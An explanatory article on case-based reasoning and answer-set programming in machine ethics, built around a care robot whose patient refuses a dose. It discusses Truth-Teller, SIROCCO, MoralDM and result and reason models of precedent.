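# Case-based reasoning and answer-set programming in machine ethics

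## The problem, the two techniques and a running example

Machine ethics is the attempt to build programs that make or assess decisions on moral grounds. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish it from computer ethics, which mostly concerns how people use computers. In machine ethics, the program itself has to handle moral considerations, such as those raised when a patient refuses treatment or an engineer may have a conflict of interest.

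Two of the many techniques researchers have tried for this come from symbolic AI, which stores knowledge as explicit statements that a person can read. Case-based reasoning decides a new problem by retrieving, comparing and adapting earlier solved problems. In answer-set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming, a person writes rules with exceptions, and a general-purpose program called a solver computes what follows from them. Both techniques appeal to people who want to see how a machine reached a moral decision and be able to dispute the decision.

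### What machine ethics asks of a program

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of the field using the philosopher James Moor's 2006 classification of ethical agents. The lowest class contains machines that have moral effects but no moral safeguards inside, such as the robot camel jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar. Next are implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine, which handles money honestly because its programmers wrote correct transactions, not because it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and works out what they imply for the situation at hand, roughly as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do. Zhong and colleagues aim for explicit agents because, they argue, technology cannot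 yet produce full ones.

Explicit agents still differ in how much they decide. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), Bruce McLaren asks how machines could support human ethical reasoning and, more ambitiously, replace it. His own programs, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, support it by presenting similarities, past cases and professional rules, from which a person draws the conclusion. Other programs recommend an action, and a robot has to carry one out.

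Researchers also have no standard metric for success, according to Zhong and colleagues, who found that many studies include no evaluation. Among researchers who do evaluate their programs, some check whether a program follows its stated principles, while others check whether its answers agree with human judgments. A program can pass one test and fail the other, since human judgments have biases.

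Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Computational ethics*, report a proposal by van Wynsberghe and Robbins for a moratorium on the sale of robots advertised as having ethical reasoning skills. They also raise the worry that people who rely on moral AI will lose practice in moral reasoning. The argument for such robots starts from the shortage of caregivers in hospitals and nursing homes. Robots will probably fill part of the gap, and a robot in that job will face moral trade-offs whether or not anyone designed it to handle them.

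Builders usually want these programs to give reasons as well as verdicts. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that even verified ethical behaviour would not justify trust in an autonomous system, and that people also need an account of what caused each decision. Awad and colleagues add that a black-box method, one whose inner workings users cannot follow, undermines trust, and that people will not use AI they do not trust. Trust seems a slightly weak basis for the argument, because people can also trust a machine that gives them plausible bad reasons. Two other arguments for giving reasons seem stronger. A program can reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason and so go wrong in the next case, and people can detect this only by seeing the reason. A stated reason also gives the people affected something to contest. Zeerak Talat and colleagues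 made that point in 2022 against Delphi, a neural model that answers everyday moral questions. According to Zhong and colleagues, Talat's group objected that automating ethical decisions in this way shuts down debate.

### The refused dose

The running example uses two invented cases. Their setting resembles that of EthEl, which Dyoub and colleagues describe as a program that takes ethical duties into account when reminding elderly patients to take their medication.

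A care robot brings a patient a dose of medicine, and the patient refuses it. The robot must either respect the refusal or tell a nurse. A patient is "competent" in the medical sense if they can understand the choice and make it.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | competent and informed | competent |
| Missing the dose | does mild harm | does serious harm |
| Decision | respect the refusal | tell the nurse |
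| Recorded reason | the patient is competent | the harm is serious |

The patient is competent in both cases, but the right decision is to respect the refusal in Case A and not in Case B, so competence alone cannot settle every refusal. Now suppose a program respects the refusal in Case A because the patient spoke politely. Its verdict matches the table, so anyone who checked only verdicts would approve the program. It would then respect a polite patient's refusal even when that led to serious harm.

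The two cases also give no decision for a patient whose competence is in doubt, or for a harm between mild and serious.

### Hand-written, trained and hybrid systems

In 2005, Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach divided systems into three kinds, a division most of the field still uses. Top-down systems follow a moral theory or a set of rules, bottom-up systems learn moral behaviour from examples, and hybrid systems do some of each. The plainer words "hand-written" and "trained" fit the first two kinds well enough.

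In a hand-written system, people state the principles and the program applies them. For the care robot, one principle might be that it respects a competent patient's refusal unless missing the dose does serious harm. Zhong and colleagues credit logic-based systems of this kind with clarity and traceability. They also find that few have been fully implemented for real situations, because people must encode all the relevant information by hand and the result is inflexible.

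A trained system learns from data. Its builders might collect thousands of refusals, each with a human verdict, and use a learning algorithm to find the pattern. Marcello Guarini did this on a small scale in 2006, with a neural network that classified cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. Delphi did it on a very large scale in 2021. Preference models, which predict the option that people would choose, are also trained systems. Trained systems return answers for situations that nobody wrote down, which hand-written systems often cannot do. However, it is hard to see why they give the answers they do, and those answers are sometimes unstable. People who tried Delphi found that they could change its answers by rewording the question.

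MedEthEx, an adviser for healthcare workers that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen published in 2006, is a hybrid of duties chosen by people and priorities learned from cases. Its designers took a short list of duties from biomedical ethics, including respect for the patient's autonomy and the avoidance of harm. For each training case, an ethicist supplied the right action and estimated how strongly each option satisfied or violated each duty. The program inferred from these judgements when one duty outweighs another.

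Case-based reasoning is hard to place in this scheme. Zhong and colleagues classify it as a bottom-up approach but call it a non-learning method, whereas its early proponents counted it as machine learning. They disagree because a case-based program works from examples, as a trained system does, but need not fit a model to them. In moral applications, people have also usually chosen the cases and the vocabulary for describing them. ASP is easier to place because its rules are hand-written unless somebody adds a learning component to produce them, which makes the system a hybrid.

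### Case-based reasoning

A physician examines a patient, recalls another with similar symptoms whom she treated two weeks ago, and starts from that diagnosis and treatment. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) introduces the method with this example and adds that the similarity must be in the symptoms, not in something like hair colour. It describes case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps, which the care robot can illustrate. Suppose that a competent patient refuses a dose at night, that missing it does serious harm, and that the only nurse is on another floor.

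1. Retrieve: the program searches its case base, the stored collection of earlier cases with their decisions, and finds that Case B is the closest match.
2. Reuse: it takes over the solution from Case B, telling the nurse, and adapts it to the new circumstances by sending a message to the other floor.
3. Revise: somebody tests the proposed solution, by applying it in the world or by asking a teacher, and repairs it if it fails.
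4. Retain: the program stores the new case, or the useful parts of it, for later problems.

General knowledge can support every step, and systems vary a lot in how much they use. Some match cases on surface features alone, while others use a model of the domain to explain why two cases are alike, which matters when the same consideration is described differently in each.

The third step, revision, is the hardest in ethics because the outcome does not show whether a decision was right. A physician learns whether a treatment worked by seeing whether the patient recovers. But if the robot calls the nurse and the patient's health improves, it may still have been wrong to override the refusal. In practice, a teacher therefore has to revise the decisions, and the quality of the case base depends on the teacher's judgment. Any poor decision the teacher misses becomes a model for later ones.

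Moral programs borrowed another idea from law. Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts studied how judges and lawyers use precedent, and that work led to HYPO, a program by Kevin Ashley. Aamodt and Plaza explain that systems in this tradition use past cases to interpret a situation and produce arguments for both parties, whereas a diagnostic system produces a single answer. Ashley later built Truth-Teller with McLaren.

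### Casuistry, the older form of the idea

People reasoned morally from cases long before computers did. The encyclopedia entry *Casuistry* traces the word to the seventeenth century, when it was a term of abuse for what theologians called cases of conscience. The practice fell into neglect after Pascal attacked it in that century. Luna, in *Reflexiones sobre los casos y la casuística en bioética*, dates its revival to 1988, when Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin published *The Abuse of Casuistry*. The book grew out of the work of a United States national commission on research with human subjects. According to a review of the book, the participants largely agreed on what to recommend in particular cases but could not agree on why.

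Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that agreed cases could support moral judgments in a way that theories could not. In *Getting Down to Cases*, the bioethicist John Arras argues that this is where they broke with the medieval casuists. The medieval writers applied universal religious precepts to particular situations, while the "new casuistry" is moral reasoning that starts from agreed cases and gives them priority over general principles. Jonsen set out the procedure in *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*. The reasoner places the new case in a series of similar ones and is guided by how it resembles and differs from a clear paradigm case. An unusual set of circumstances can in time become a paradigm itself.

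Arguing from decided cases appeals to programmers for practical reasons. In the 2006 version of *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, McLaren observed that moral principles are too abstract to use easily in formal deduction, and that philosophers have never agreed on which theory is best. A program that argues from cases can avoid both problems, at least at first.

Case-based reasoning also inherits casuistry's weaknesses. *Critiques of casuistry and why they are mistaken* collects five objections to answer them, and two bear directly on software. The first is that the conclusion depends on the choice of paradigm case. A refusal with moderate harm comes out one way if the reasoner starts from Case A and the other way if the reasoner starts from Case B. In a program, whoever stocked the case base and defined similarity makes that choice. The second objection is that casuistry cannot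 state the grounds of its conclusions. Builders can partly answer this by storing a reason with each decision, as the table above does, but then people have to agree on the reasons, and the commission's members could not.

### Answer-set programming

ASP instead starts with general rules. A rule states that a conclusion holds if certain things are true and certain others cannot be shown. For the care robot, one rule could be that it respects a competent patient's refusal unless the program can show that missing the dose does serious harm. Under a second rule, the robot would send for the nurse when the program can show this. Given the facts of Case A, the solver concludes that the robot should respect the refusal. If the harm is changed from mild to serious, the solver no longer draws that conclusion, even though the rules are the same. Dyoub and colleagues think this behaviour suits ethics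 particularly well, because moral rules hold by default but allow exceptions. The programmer writes the rules and the solver searches for a solution, so a reader can in principle check the program's moral content line by line. But somebody has to think of each exception, or of a more general rule that covers it, before the program can apply it.

### From 1994 to 2026

Case-based work in machine ethics began in 1994, when Ashley and McLaren presented Truth-Teller, a program that compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley followed with *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995). SIROCCO, introduced in 2003, takes a new dilemma in engineering ethics and retrieves relevant past cases and provisions of professional codes, drawing on the published decisions of an ethics board of American engineers.

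Several logic-based projects followed soon afterwards. MedEthEx learned its rule about duties in 2006. In 2007 Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used ASP to formalise three ethical positions: Aristotle's, Kant's, and Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant. In 2015 and 2017 Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Ganascia modelled a range of moral principles using ASP and the event calculus, a notation for describing which events occur and which facts start or stop being true as a result.

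The field then began to use much more data. The Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, collected over 40 million decisions from the public about unavoidable car accidents, and Delphi followed three years later. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues called case-based reasoning noticeably outdated and attributed this to the rise of machine learning, which has a similar goal and appears to scale better. Their catalogue partly supports this, since the only work it lists under case-based reasoning is Ashley and McLaren's, from 1994 and 2003.

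The verdict fits the stand-alone programs of that period better than it fits the idea of arguing from cases. The same survey describes a 2024 elder-care robot by Ramanayake and Nallur that uses case-based reasoning and expert knowledge to decide when it may bend one of its rules. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a collection of cases with public judgments attached, to serve as precedents for how language models should answer. Researchers have also extended the rule-based approach. In 2019, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi combined ASP with a program that learns further rules from examples. Others have taken different approaches; *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), for example, bases a framework for artificial moral cognition on virtue ethics. Machine learning still dominates AI in 2026, so anyone who builds a moral program from cases or rules has to show what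 it offers that a trained model does not.

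## How programs compare moral cases

A case-based program's answers depend on which cases its builders count as similar. Two cases are morally similar to the extent that whatever supported the decision in one is also present in the other. This definition excludes hair colour and politeness, but it does not specify which features a programmer should compare. Marvin Minsky noticed the general problem in 1958, writing that each problem domain has "its own relevant kinds of similarity". Rissland (2006), who quotes him, thinks researchers still have not studied this problem nearly enough.

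Programs have compared moral cases by their features, reasons and relational structure. Features are facts that fit into a table, such as whether the patient is competent and how serious the harm would be. They are easy to record and match.

Reasons can connect cases that have few features in common. If one patient refuses a bath and another refuses a dose of medicine, a care robot should respect both refusals for the same reason, because a competent person has made a choice about their own body. Whether two reasons match depends on how abstractly the builder describes them. "Respect a refusal of medicine" covers only the second refusal, "respect a competent person's choice" covers both, and "do what is good for people" covers almost any case.

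Relational structure concerns who does what to whom, and what causes what. Suppose a competent patient refuses a dose that would stop an infection from spreading, and missing it would seriously harm the patient in the next bed. This case has the same features as Case B, since the patient is competent and the harm is serious. But the person who refuses is not the person who would be harmed, and most people would think this strengthens the case for telling the nurse.

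### Features: a robot that may give false praise

In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues present a design from the Georgia Institute of Technology that compares only features. In the paper's example, an older adult practises sorting pills, which can frustrate someone with memory problems. When the person makes a mistake, the robot either gives an accurate assessment or offers false encouragement to keep them engaged.

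The designers took their cases from surveys. In January 2020 they collected 100 responses from ordinary adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, as cases of "folk morality". The next month they invited 30 ethics experts to answer a survey according to five theories (utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics) and received 22 valid responses. Each theory has its own set of cases, and someone must choose a theory before the robot starts work.

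The program describes each situation by whether the person is performing acceptably or poorly and whether they are calm or frustrated. It calculates the distance between the current situation and each stored case, then selects the nearest. Only four situations are possible, so if the case base covers all four, the program always finds an exact match and is equivalent to a lookup table with four rows for each theory.

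Each stored case contains a probability for each action rather than a decision. The designers derived these probabilities from the survey, and the program uses them to pick an action at random. The robot could therefore be honest about one mistake and lie about the next in identical circumstances. The designers wanted to vary the robot's gestures to avoid repetition, which is sensible, but varying whether it tells the truth is harder to defend. If 60% of respondents preferred honesty, that would be some evidence in favour of honesty, but it would not give the robot a reason to lie 40% of the time.

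Chen and colleagues note that builders can add more features, and the design seems to need them. For example, neither existing feature records whether the mistake would be dangerous with real medicine. The researchers planned to study how people react to the robot in pill sorting and in a game with a child, but they were still implementing the design and report no results from either study.

### Reasons: Truth-Teller

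Truth-Teller, the program from the 1990s that compares dilemmas about honesty, represents the reasons why features of a case matter, which the robot would lack even if it were given more features. Its builders, McLaren and Ashley, drew on a procedure by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. The reasoner first identifies the relevant principles and duties, the available options, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ. For each option, the reasoner then finds a paradigm case in which that option would be justifiable, and finally decides which paradigm is closest to the case at hand. McLaren and Ashley automated part of this procedure, so Truth-Teller makes the kind of comparison needed for the final step, using two cases that a person supplies.

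The person supplies each case as a network of symbols rather than as a story. The network lists who might tell the truth, who would hear it, who else it would affect, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The program has a taxonomy of about 80 relationships between people, which it groups into more abstract types, such as authority or high-trust relationships. A second taxonomy places every specific reason under one of four general ones, which are fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these four on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book about lying.

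In one example, Victor is a young lawyer with his own business, and a client needs a complex transaction that Victor has never done before. He must decide whether to tell the client that he is inexperienced. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. He must decide whether to ignore this. The program compares the two dilemmas in four phases.

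1. **Alignment.** The program matches the actions and reasons in one case with those in the other. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, while Terry has a reason to enforce the rules for the sake of the other teams. These reasons are not identical, but both fall under fairness, so the program links them at that level. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty. Victor has no equivalent, and the program marks this as a difference.
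2. **Qualification.** The program labels the strength of each reason. Victor's duty to disclose involves high trust and high duty because he is advising a client. Terry's duty to the opposing players gets only average labels. Both reasons count as principled, since an ethical principle supports them, and as altruistic, since they benefit somebody else. The program concludes that fairness is a stronger reason for Victor.
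3. **Marshalling.** The program decides which similarities and differences to present. It first assigns the pair to one of five types of comparison. Victor and Terry have similar reasons both for speaking and for staying silent, so their dilemmas count as comparable. The program will therefore begin with the shared reasons and then argue over which man has the better grounds for telling the truth.
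4. **Interpretation.** The program turns the selected material into English by following a network of sentence patterns.

The resulting text contains arguments for both sides. Victor has the stronger duty because his client trusts him. But Terry can set an example to children, and he would probably gain little competitive advantage from silence. Terry's reasons for honesty are also entirely principled and altruistic, whereas Victor might disclose his inexperience partly to win goodwill. The program does not rank the arguments or generate a recommendation for either man.

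In the second phase, the program counts reason X as stronger than reason Y if X has higher criticality, meaning that more serious consequences depend on it, or if X is ahead on at least one of four labels (trust, duty, altruism and principle) and behind on none. The program therefore doesn't have to decide how much trust is worth how much altruism. However, two reasons can each count as stronger than the other if one has graver consequences and the other involves more trust. That may be tolerable in a program that presents arguments for both sides, but a program that had to choose would need a way to resolve the conflict.

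The program also changes its approach when the stakes differ greatly. In another comparison, a murderer looking for his ex-wife asks Josh where she lives, and she is Josh's neighbour. Because a life depends on Josh's answer, the program describes his dilemma and Victor's as difficult to compare. It starts with the danger to the neighbour, then lists Victor's much less critical reasons, and does not argue about which man has the better case for honesty. This seems right, because matching two reasons for silence in the abstract would not tell us much if one is financial gain and the other is preventing a murder.

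McLaren and Ashley asked five professional ethicists to grade the program's texts from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. In the first test, the ethicists graded 20 program texts about randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two human texts, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. They knew that some texts came from people and some from a program, but not which. In the second test, they graded five program texts as a set, each comparing Victor with a different person.

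| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, all about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The two human texts scored very differently. One had the highest mean on all three measures, at 9.0, 8.8 and 8.8, so judging from the human average, the other must have scored roughly 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. Two of the program's texts scored higher than the second human text on every measure. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging but gave it little weight, because they had only two human texts and the people had not compared the same pairs of cases as the program. They suspected that scores rose in the second test partly because keeping one case fixed made it easier for graders to see the program adjusting to context. Strong is among the five people they thank for taking part, so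 one grader had probably helped to inspire the program.

The ethicists' written criticisms may be more useful than their grades. Several complained that the program did no "what if" analysis. A person advising Victor might ask whether he could bring in an experienced colleague, and whether he would still need to disclose anything if he did. The program treats the facts it receives as fixed. McLaren and Ashley considered letting it change a case's factors, the features that count for one decision or another, much as Ashley had done in his legal work.

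Graders also disliked some of the abstract matches. One questioned the use of "producing benefit" to connect professional status with financial gain, and suggested that something more specific, such as selfish benefits from a job, might connect them better. McLaren and Ashley suggested that the taxonomy might need changing, or that people usually think in terms of exact matches when they reflect on dilemmas. Either way, much of the program's moral judgment comes from the taxonomy its builders wrote. A version for the care robot would ignore a patient's politeness only if nobody had entered it as a reason.

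### Principles and the facts that experts attach to them: SIROCCO

SIROCCO takes more of this material from experts. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) begins with the problem that ethical principles have open texture, which means that nothing fixes in advance how their terms apply to new facts. A program cannot deduce from "respect the patient's autonomy" whether a drowsy patient's refusal is an autonomous choice. An intensional definition, which states the conditions for applying a principle, would solve this, but McLaren considers such definitions difficult or impossible to write for ethics.

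McLaren used extensional definitions, which define something by its instances. Suppose a hospital committee had decided ten cases in which patients refused treatment, and had explained each time which facts made autonomy relevant. A program could store ten links between the principle of autonomy and particular facts without anyone having defined autonomy. When a new refusal involved similar facts, the program could suggest that the principle was relevant and show the earlier cases. McLaren calls this operationalising a principle. It is close to casuistry because the principle's meaning comes from decisions about cases.

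For SIROCCO, the experts were the engineering ethics board whose published decisions supply its cases. McLaren and Ashley formed their hypothesis in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* after studying hundreds of opinions in professional ethics. They needed a common vocabulary for cases, since two people can describe the same event so differently that a program finds no match. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes a deliberately limited language for representing cases and a web tool that helps people use it consistently. It also reports an experiment on the first phase of SIROCCO's retrieval, including its sensitivity to small variations in how a case is described. That sensitivity matters a great deal because an engineer with a new problem will not word it as the board would.

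McLaren then tested whether the links between principles and facts were useful. He ran an ablation experiment, which removes one component of a system to measure its effect. Without the information from the experts' explanations, SIROCCO was worse at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to new problems. The complete program also outperformed one that searched the full text of the cases without using that information.

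The ablation is probably the more lasting result. Text search has improved greatly since 2003, so beating the search programs of that time does not show that SIROCCO would beat a current one. The ablation compares SIROCCO only with itself, so it still gives evidence that the experts' explanations contain something worth storing. Researchers still see a use for storing such information. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (2027) points out that similarity scores from embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text, do not show which aspects of two cases are related.

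Both of McLaren's experiments measure whether the program finds relevant material, but not whether anybody makes a better decision after reading it. SIROCCO does not decide whether an engineer acted ethically or treat the board's earlier decisions as binding.

### Structure: MoralDM

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, a program that uses cases to reach its own decisions. The researchers wanted it to decide as people do, including when people choose an option with a worse total outcome. In one of their dilemmas, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original psychological study tended not to divert the convoy.

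MoralDM accounts for such choices with sacred values, which people refuse to trade against other goods. When a sacred value is involved, people are less sensitive to quantities and prefer inaction to an action that violates the value. The program applies this idea using rules together with analogies to dilemmas it has already solved.

The analogies rely on structure mapping, a theory of human analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. A program called the Structure-Mapping Engine takes two descriptions in logical notation and searches for the best alignment between them. It gives priority to matching connected systems of relations, such as an action that causes one group to die and another to survive, over isolated resemblances. It then uses the solved case to fill in anything missing from the new one, which can include the decision.

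MoralDM can compare the famine dilemma to one it has already solved, about road safety. A safety programme saves 50 lives a year in one area. Moving its money elsewhere would save 200 lives, but the 50 would be lost. Moving the money corresponds to diverting the convoy, because each action saves a larger group and causes deaths in a smaller one, though the stories otherwise have little in common. MoralDM's solution was not to move the money, so the analogy supports leaving the convoy alone. When several solved cases pass a similarity threshold, MoralDM selects the choice that most of them support.

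The rules work with numbers. The program adds up the good and bad consequences of each option and asks whether the totals, A and B, are close:

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)

Here k is a tolerance between 0 and 1. A sacred value raises k, which makes the program less sensitive to quantity because larger differences then count as close. If no sacred value is involved, the program chooses the option with the higher total. If one is involved, the program chooses the option that does not violate it when the totals are close, and the option with the higher total when they are far apart. A big enough difference in consequences can therefore override a sacred value, which seems to fit how many people behave, though not how they describe their values.

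The published example does not fit this formula. Diverting the convoy scores 900 and leaving it alone scores −900. Dehghani and colleagues report that these totals count as close once k rises to 1, but the totals differ by 1,800 and the formula allows a difference of at most 900. The program itself presumably handles negative numbers differently from the formula.

If the rules and the analogies disagree, MoralDM uses the answer from the rules, and if only one of them gives an answer, it uses that one. In a first experiment with eight dilemmas, MoralDM matched the majority of human participants every time, although the analogies failed in three. One of these failed because it came first, when the program had no solved cases yet. A second experiment used 12 dilemmas, and the researchers had to encode eight of them by hand because their language software could not translate them. MoralDM got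 11 right, as did the analogies alone, while the rules alone got eight. In one dilemma about Israeli settlements, the rules failed because the program had no information that land could be a sacred value. The analogies could still handle dilemmas of this sort by matching them to others, such as one in which a nature preserve was sacred.

This is a real advantage of cases over rules, but the scores need careful interpretation. Blass and Forbus (2015), who worked on MoralDM's successor in the same laboratory, explain in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* that they left most of the available dilemmas out of their own test because the right answer to those dilemmas was always "do nothing", and a program could do well by chance. If "do nothing" was also the right answer to all 12 dilemmas in the second experiment, a program that always did nothing would have scored 12, one more than MoralDM.

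"Right" also means only that MoralDM agreed with most participants. If people are wrong to let 1,000 refugees die instead of 100, MoralDM reproduces their mistake. That is fine in a model of human psychology, but would need further justification in a program that makes decisions for people.

A third experiment tested how the analogies improve with experience. The researchers built 254 case libraries from eight solved dilemmas and tried each library on the dilemmas it did not contain. Larger libraries produced more correct answers and fewer failures to answer. The proportion of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

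### Generalisations or individual cases

The most similar case is sometimes the wrong one for a program to use. Blass and Forbus illustrate this with two dilemmas about a bomb that threatens nine guests in a restaurant. In one, somebody can throw the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest. In the other, somebody can throw one guest onto the bomb. Each action kills one person and saves nine, but participants generally accepted the first and rejected the second. Blass and Forbus explain the difference by a simple form of the doctrine of double effect, under which causing harm is permissible as a side effect of preventing greater harm but not as the means of preventing it. The guest on the patio dies as a side effect, whereas the guest thrown onto the bomb is the means of saving the others.

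If a program has stored one bomb dilemma and is given the other, the stored one is likely to look like the best match, but its decision is the wrong one to copy. Comparing structure in detail can help, but MoralDM did this with every case in its memory, which would take far too long in a large library. Blass and Forbus therefore added a quick search that uses a crude numerical summary of each case to select up to three candidates for full structure mapping. However, this search relies on surface similarity, which is what makes the bomb dilemmas confusing.

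One program merges similar cases into generalisations. When it combines several solved dilemmas, it records how often each fact occurs among them. A fact that appears in one of five cases gets a probability of one fifth, and the program ignores facts whose probability falls below a cutoff. Details such as bombs and trolleys tend to drop out as cases accumulate, while the relations that the cases share remain. A generalisation works somewhat like a rule, but the program never writes it out as one, unlike programs that induce explicit rules.

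Blass and Forbus tested this on eight dilemmas in four confusing pairs. For each dilemma, they trained the program on every possible selection from the other seven. Three of those seven had the same kind of answer and four had the opposite kind. The program searched generalisations, individual cases or both. As a benchmark, they had it compare the new dilemma with every stored case in full.

With one to four training cases, it made no difference what the program searched. With five to seven, searching only generalisations gave better results than searching individual cases or a mixture, and matched the exhaustive benchmark. Opposite cases in the library worsened performance when the program searched individual cases or the mixture, but had no significant effect when it searched generalisations. The program also had to reject fewer analogies when it searched generalisations, and this number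 did not grow significantly as the library grew. These results are encouraging for the use of larger case bases.

The accuracy figures mean less than they appear to. The program rejects any analogy that implies something false about the new dilemma. Blass and Forbus explain that, because of this check, all their methods could only give the right answer or none in the test. A perfect score therefore shows that the program always found an acceptable analogy, but not that it could recognise a bad answer without the check. They also compare their results with those of MoralDM, which reached at most 75%, and say that both used the same eight dilemmas. However, the two papers describe the dilemmas differently. In the 2008 paper, people always chose the option with the lower total, while in the 2015 paper they accepted trades such as killing one to save nine in half the cases.

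Blass and Forbus write that the program followed the doctrine of double effect without being given the rule, which is true in a limited sense. Hand-written rules had already classified each harm as a means or a side effect, and each training case came with a statement of which facts justified the decision. The program had to learn to match cases on these facts, which is easier than discovering that they matter. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary and acknowledge that the small domain and predefined rules simplified the task.

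They hoped to extend the method to cultural stories such as Aesop's fables, from which a program might learn values as children do. More recent work from their laboratory, Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), starts instead from norms that people state outright, such as a rule against eating in the library. It develops ways to resolve conflicts between these norms and decide which ones a machine can safely adopt.

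## When earlier decisions settle a new case

Truth-Teller, SIROCCO and MoralDM treat old cases as suggestions, whereas a precedent in the strict sense limits how anyone may decide later cases. Judges in common-law countries such as England sometimes have to follow a precedent they dislike. A program that uses binding precedents needs a test of whether an old decision settles a new case. A similarity score is not enough, because it doesn't show how similar two cases must be before one binds the other.

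Researchers in AI and law have developed two such tests, the result model and the reason model. The two tests give different answers in Case C, where a competent patient refuses a dose and missing it does mild harm. The robot has no information on whether anyone has informed the patient about the medicine.

### Cases as opposed factors

Both models describe a case by its factors, each of which favours one of two sides. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* defines a case as ⟨X, R → s, s⟩, where X is the set of factors present in the case, R → s is the rule that gives the reason for the decision, and s is the winning side. The reason R consists of factors in X that favour s.

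In "competent → respect", the arrow means that a patient's competence is a reason to respect a refusal, though other reasons may outweigh it.

| | For respecting the refusal | For telling the nurse | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | competent, informed | mild harm | respect | competent |
| Case B | competent | serious harm | tell | serious harm |
| Case C | competent | mild harm | open | none yet |

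This notation treats mild and serious harm as unrelated, so a program that uses it has no information that serious harm is worse. Canavotto mentions extensions in which a factor can have several values, but Case C does not need them.

### The result model

Under the result model, a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) expresses this test, which comes from the philosopher John Horty, as two conditions on sets of factors. The new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked.

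Case C meets the second condition for Case A, since its only factor for telling the nurse is mild harm, which was also present in A. But it fails the first, because A's patient was informed and C's patient is not known to be. Case B doesn't settle C either, because B's winning factor was serious harm and C has only mild harm. The result model therefore leaves C open, and the robot may either respect the refusal or tell the nurse.

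This test is cautious. Oddly, it makes a precedent bind fewer later cases when more factors favoured the winner. A decision that everyone found easy because nearly every factor favoured one side settles little beyond nearly identical cases.

### The reason model

Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon developed the reason model from a theory of precedent by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Unlike the result model, the reason model uses the recorded reason for a decision. Whoever decides a case ranks that reason above all the losing factors in the case, singly or together. Any larger set of factors that contains the reason also ranks above them. A later decision is permissible only if it doesn't reverse a ranking from an earlier decision.

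For Case C, the steps are as follows.

1. In Case A, the reason was competence and the losing factor was mild harm. The decision therefore established the ranking {mild harm} < {competent}.
2. Suppose the robot tells the nurse in Case C. It needs a reason, and the only available one is mild harm.
3. That decision would establish the ranking {competent} < {mild harm}, because competence would be on the losing side.
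4. The two rankings contradict each other, so the robot may not tell the nurse.
5. Suppose instead that the robot respects the refusal because the patient is competent. This repeats the ranking from Case A. It also fits with Case B, which established {competent} < {serious harm}, because nobody has to weigh serious harm in C.

The robot must therefore respect the refusal. The patient in A was informed, but that makes no difference, because the person who decided A did not rely on that fact.

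If the recorded reason in A had been "competent and informed", A would have ranked only that pair of factors above mild harm, and Case C would have been open in the reason model too. When every decision cites all the factors on the winning side, the two models always agree. They therefore disagree about C only because of how someone recorded the reason in A. A nurse might write "the patient is competent" while assuming that a valid refusal is also informed. The robot would then respect uninformed refusals, so the system's builders should probably ask the nurse whether the recorded reason would have been enough by itself.

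The reason model still leaves room to treat later cases differently. Suppose someone has misled the patient in C about what the medicine does, and the program counts this as a factor for telling the nurse. The robot may then tell the nurse and cite the misinformation, which no precedent has weighed. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent.

### Acquiring norms one decision at a time

In 2022 Canavotto and Horty proposed that machines could acquire norms in this way. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) describes this as a hybrid approach to machine ethics, modelled on how common-law courts decide cases, and applies it to a robot childminder.

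1. A machine that works among people needs a large amount of normative information, especially about which considerations outweigh which.
2. Writing all of it in a formal language is impractical. Machine learning leaves people unsure what the system has learned, and makes its decisions harder to justify. WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems*, which describes a later project that Horty helps to lead, makes both points.
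3. Common-law courts have built up large bodies of norms by deciding one dispute at a time and giving reasons.
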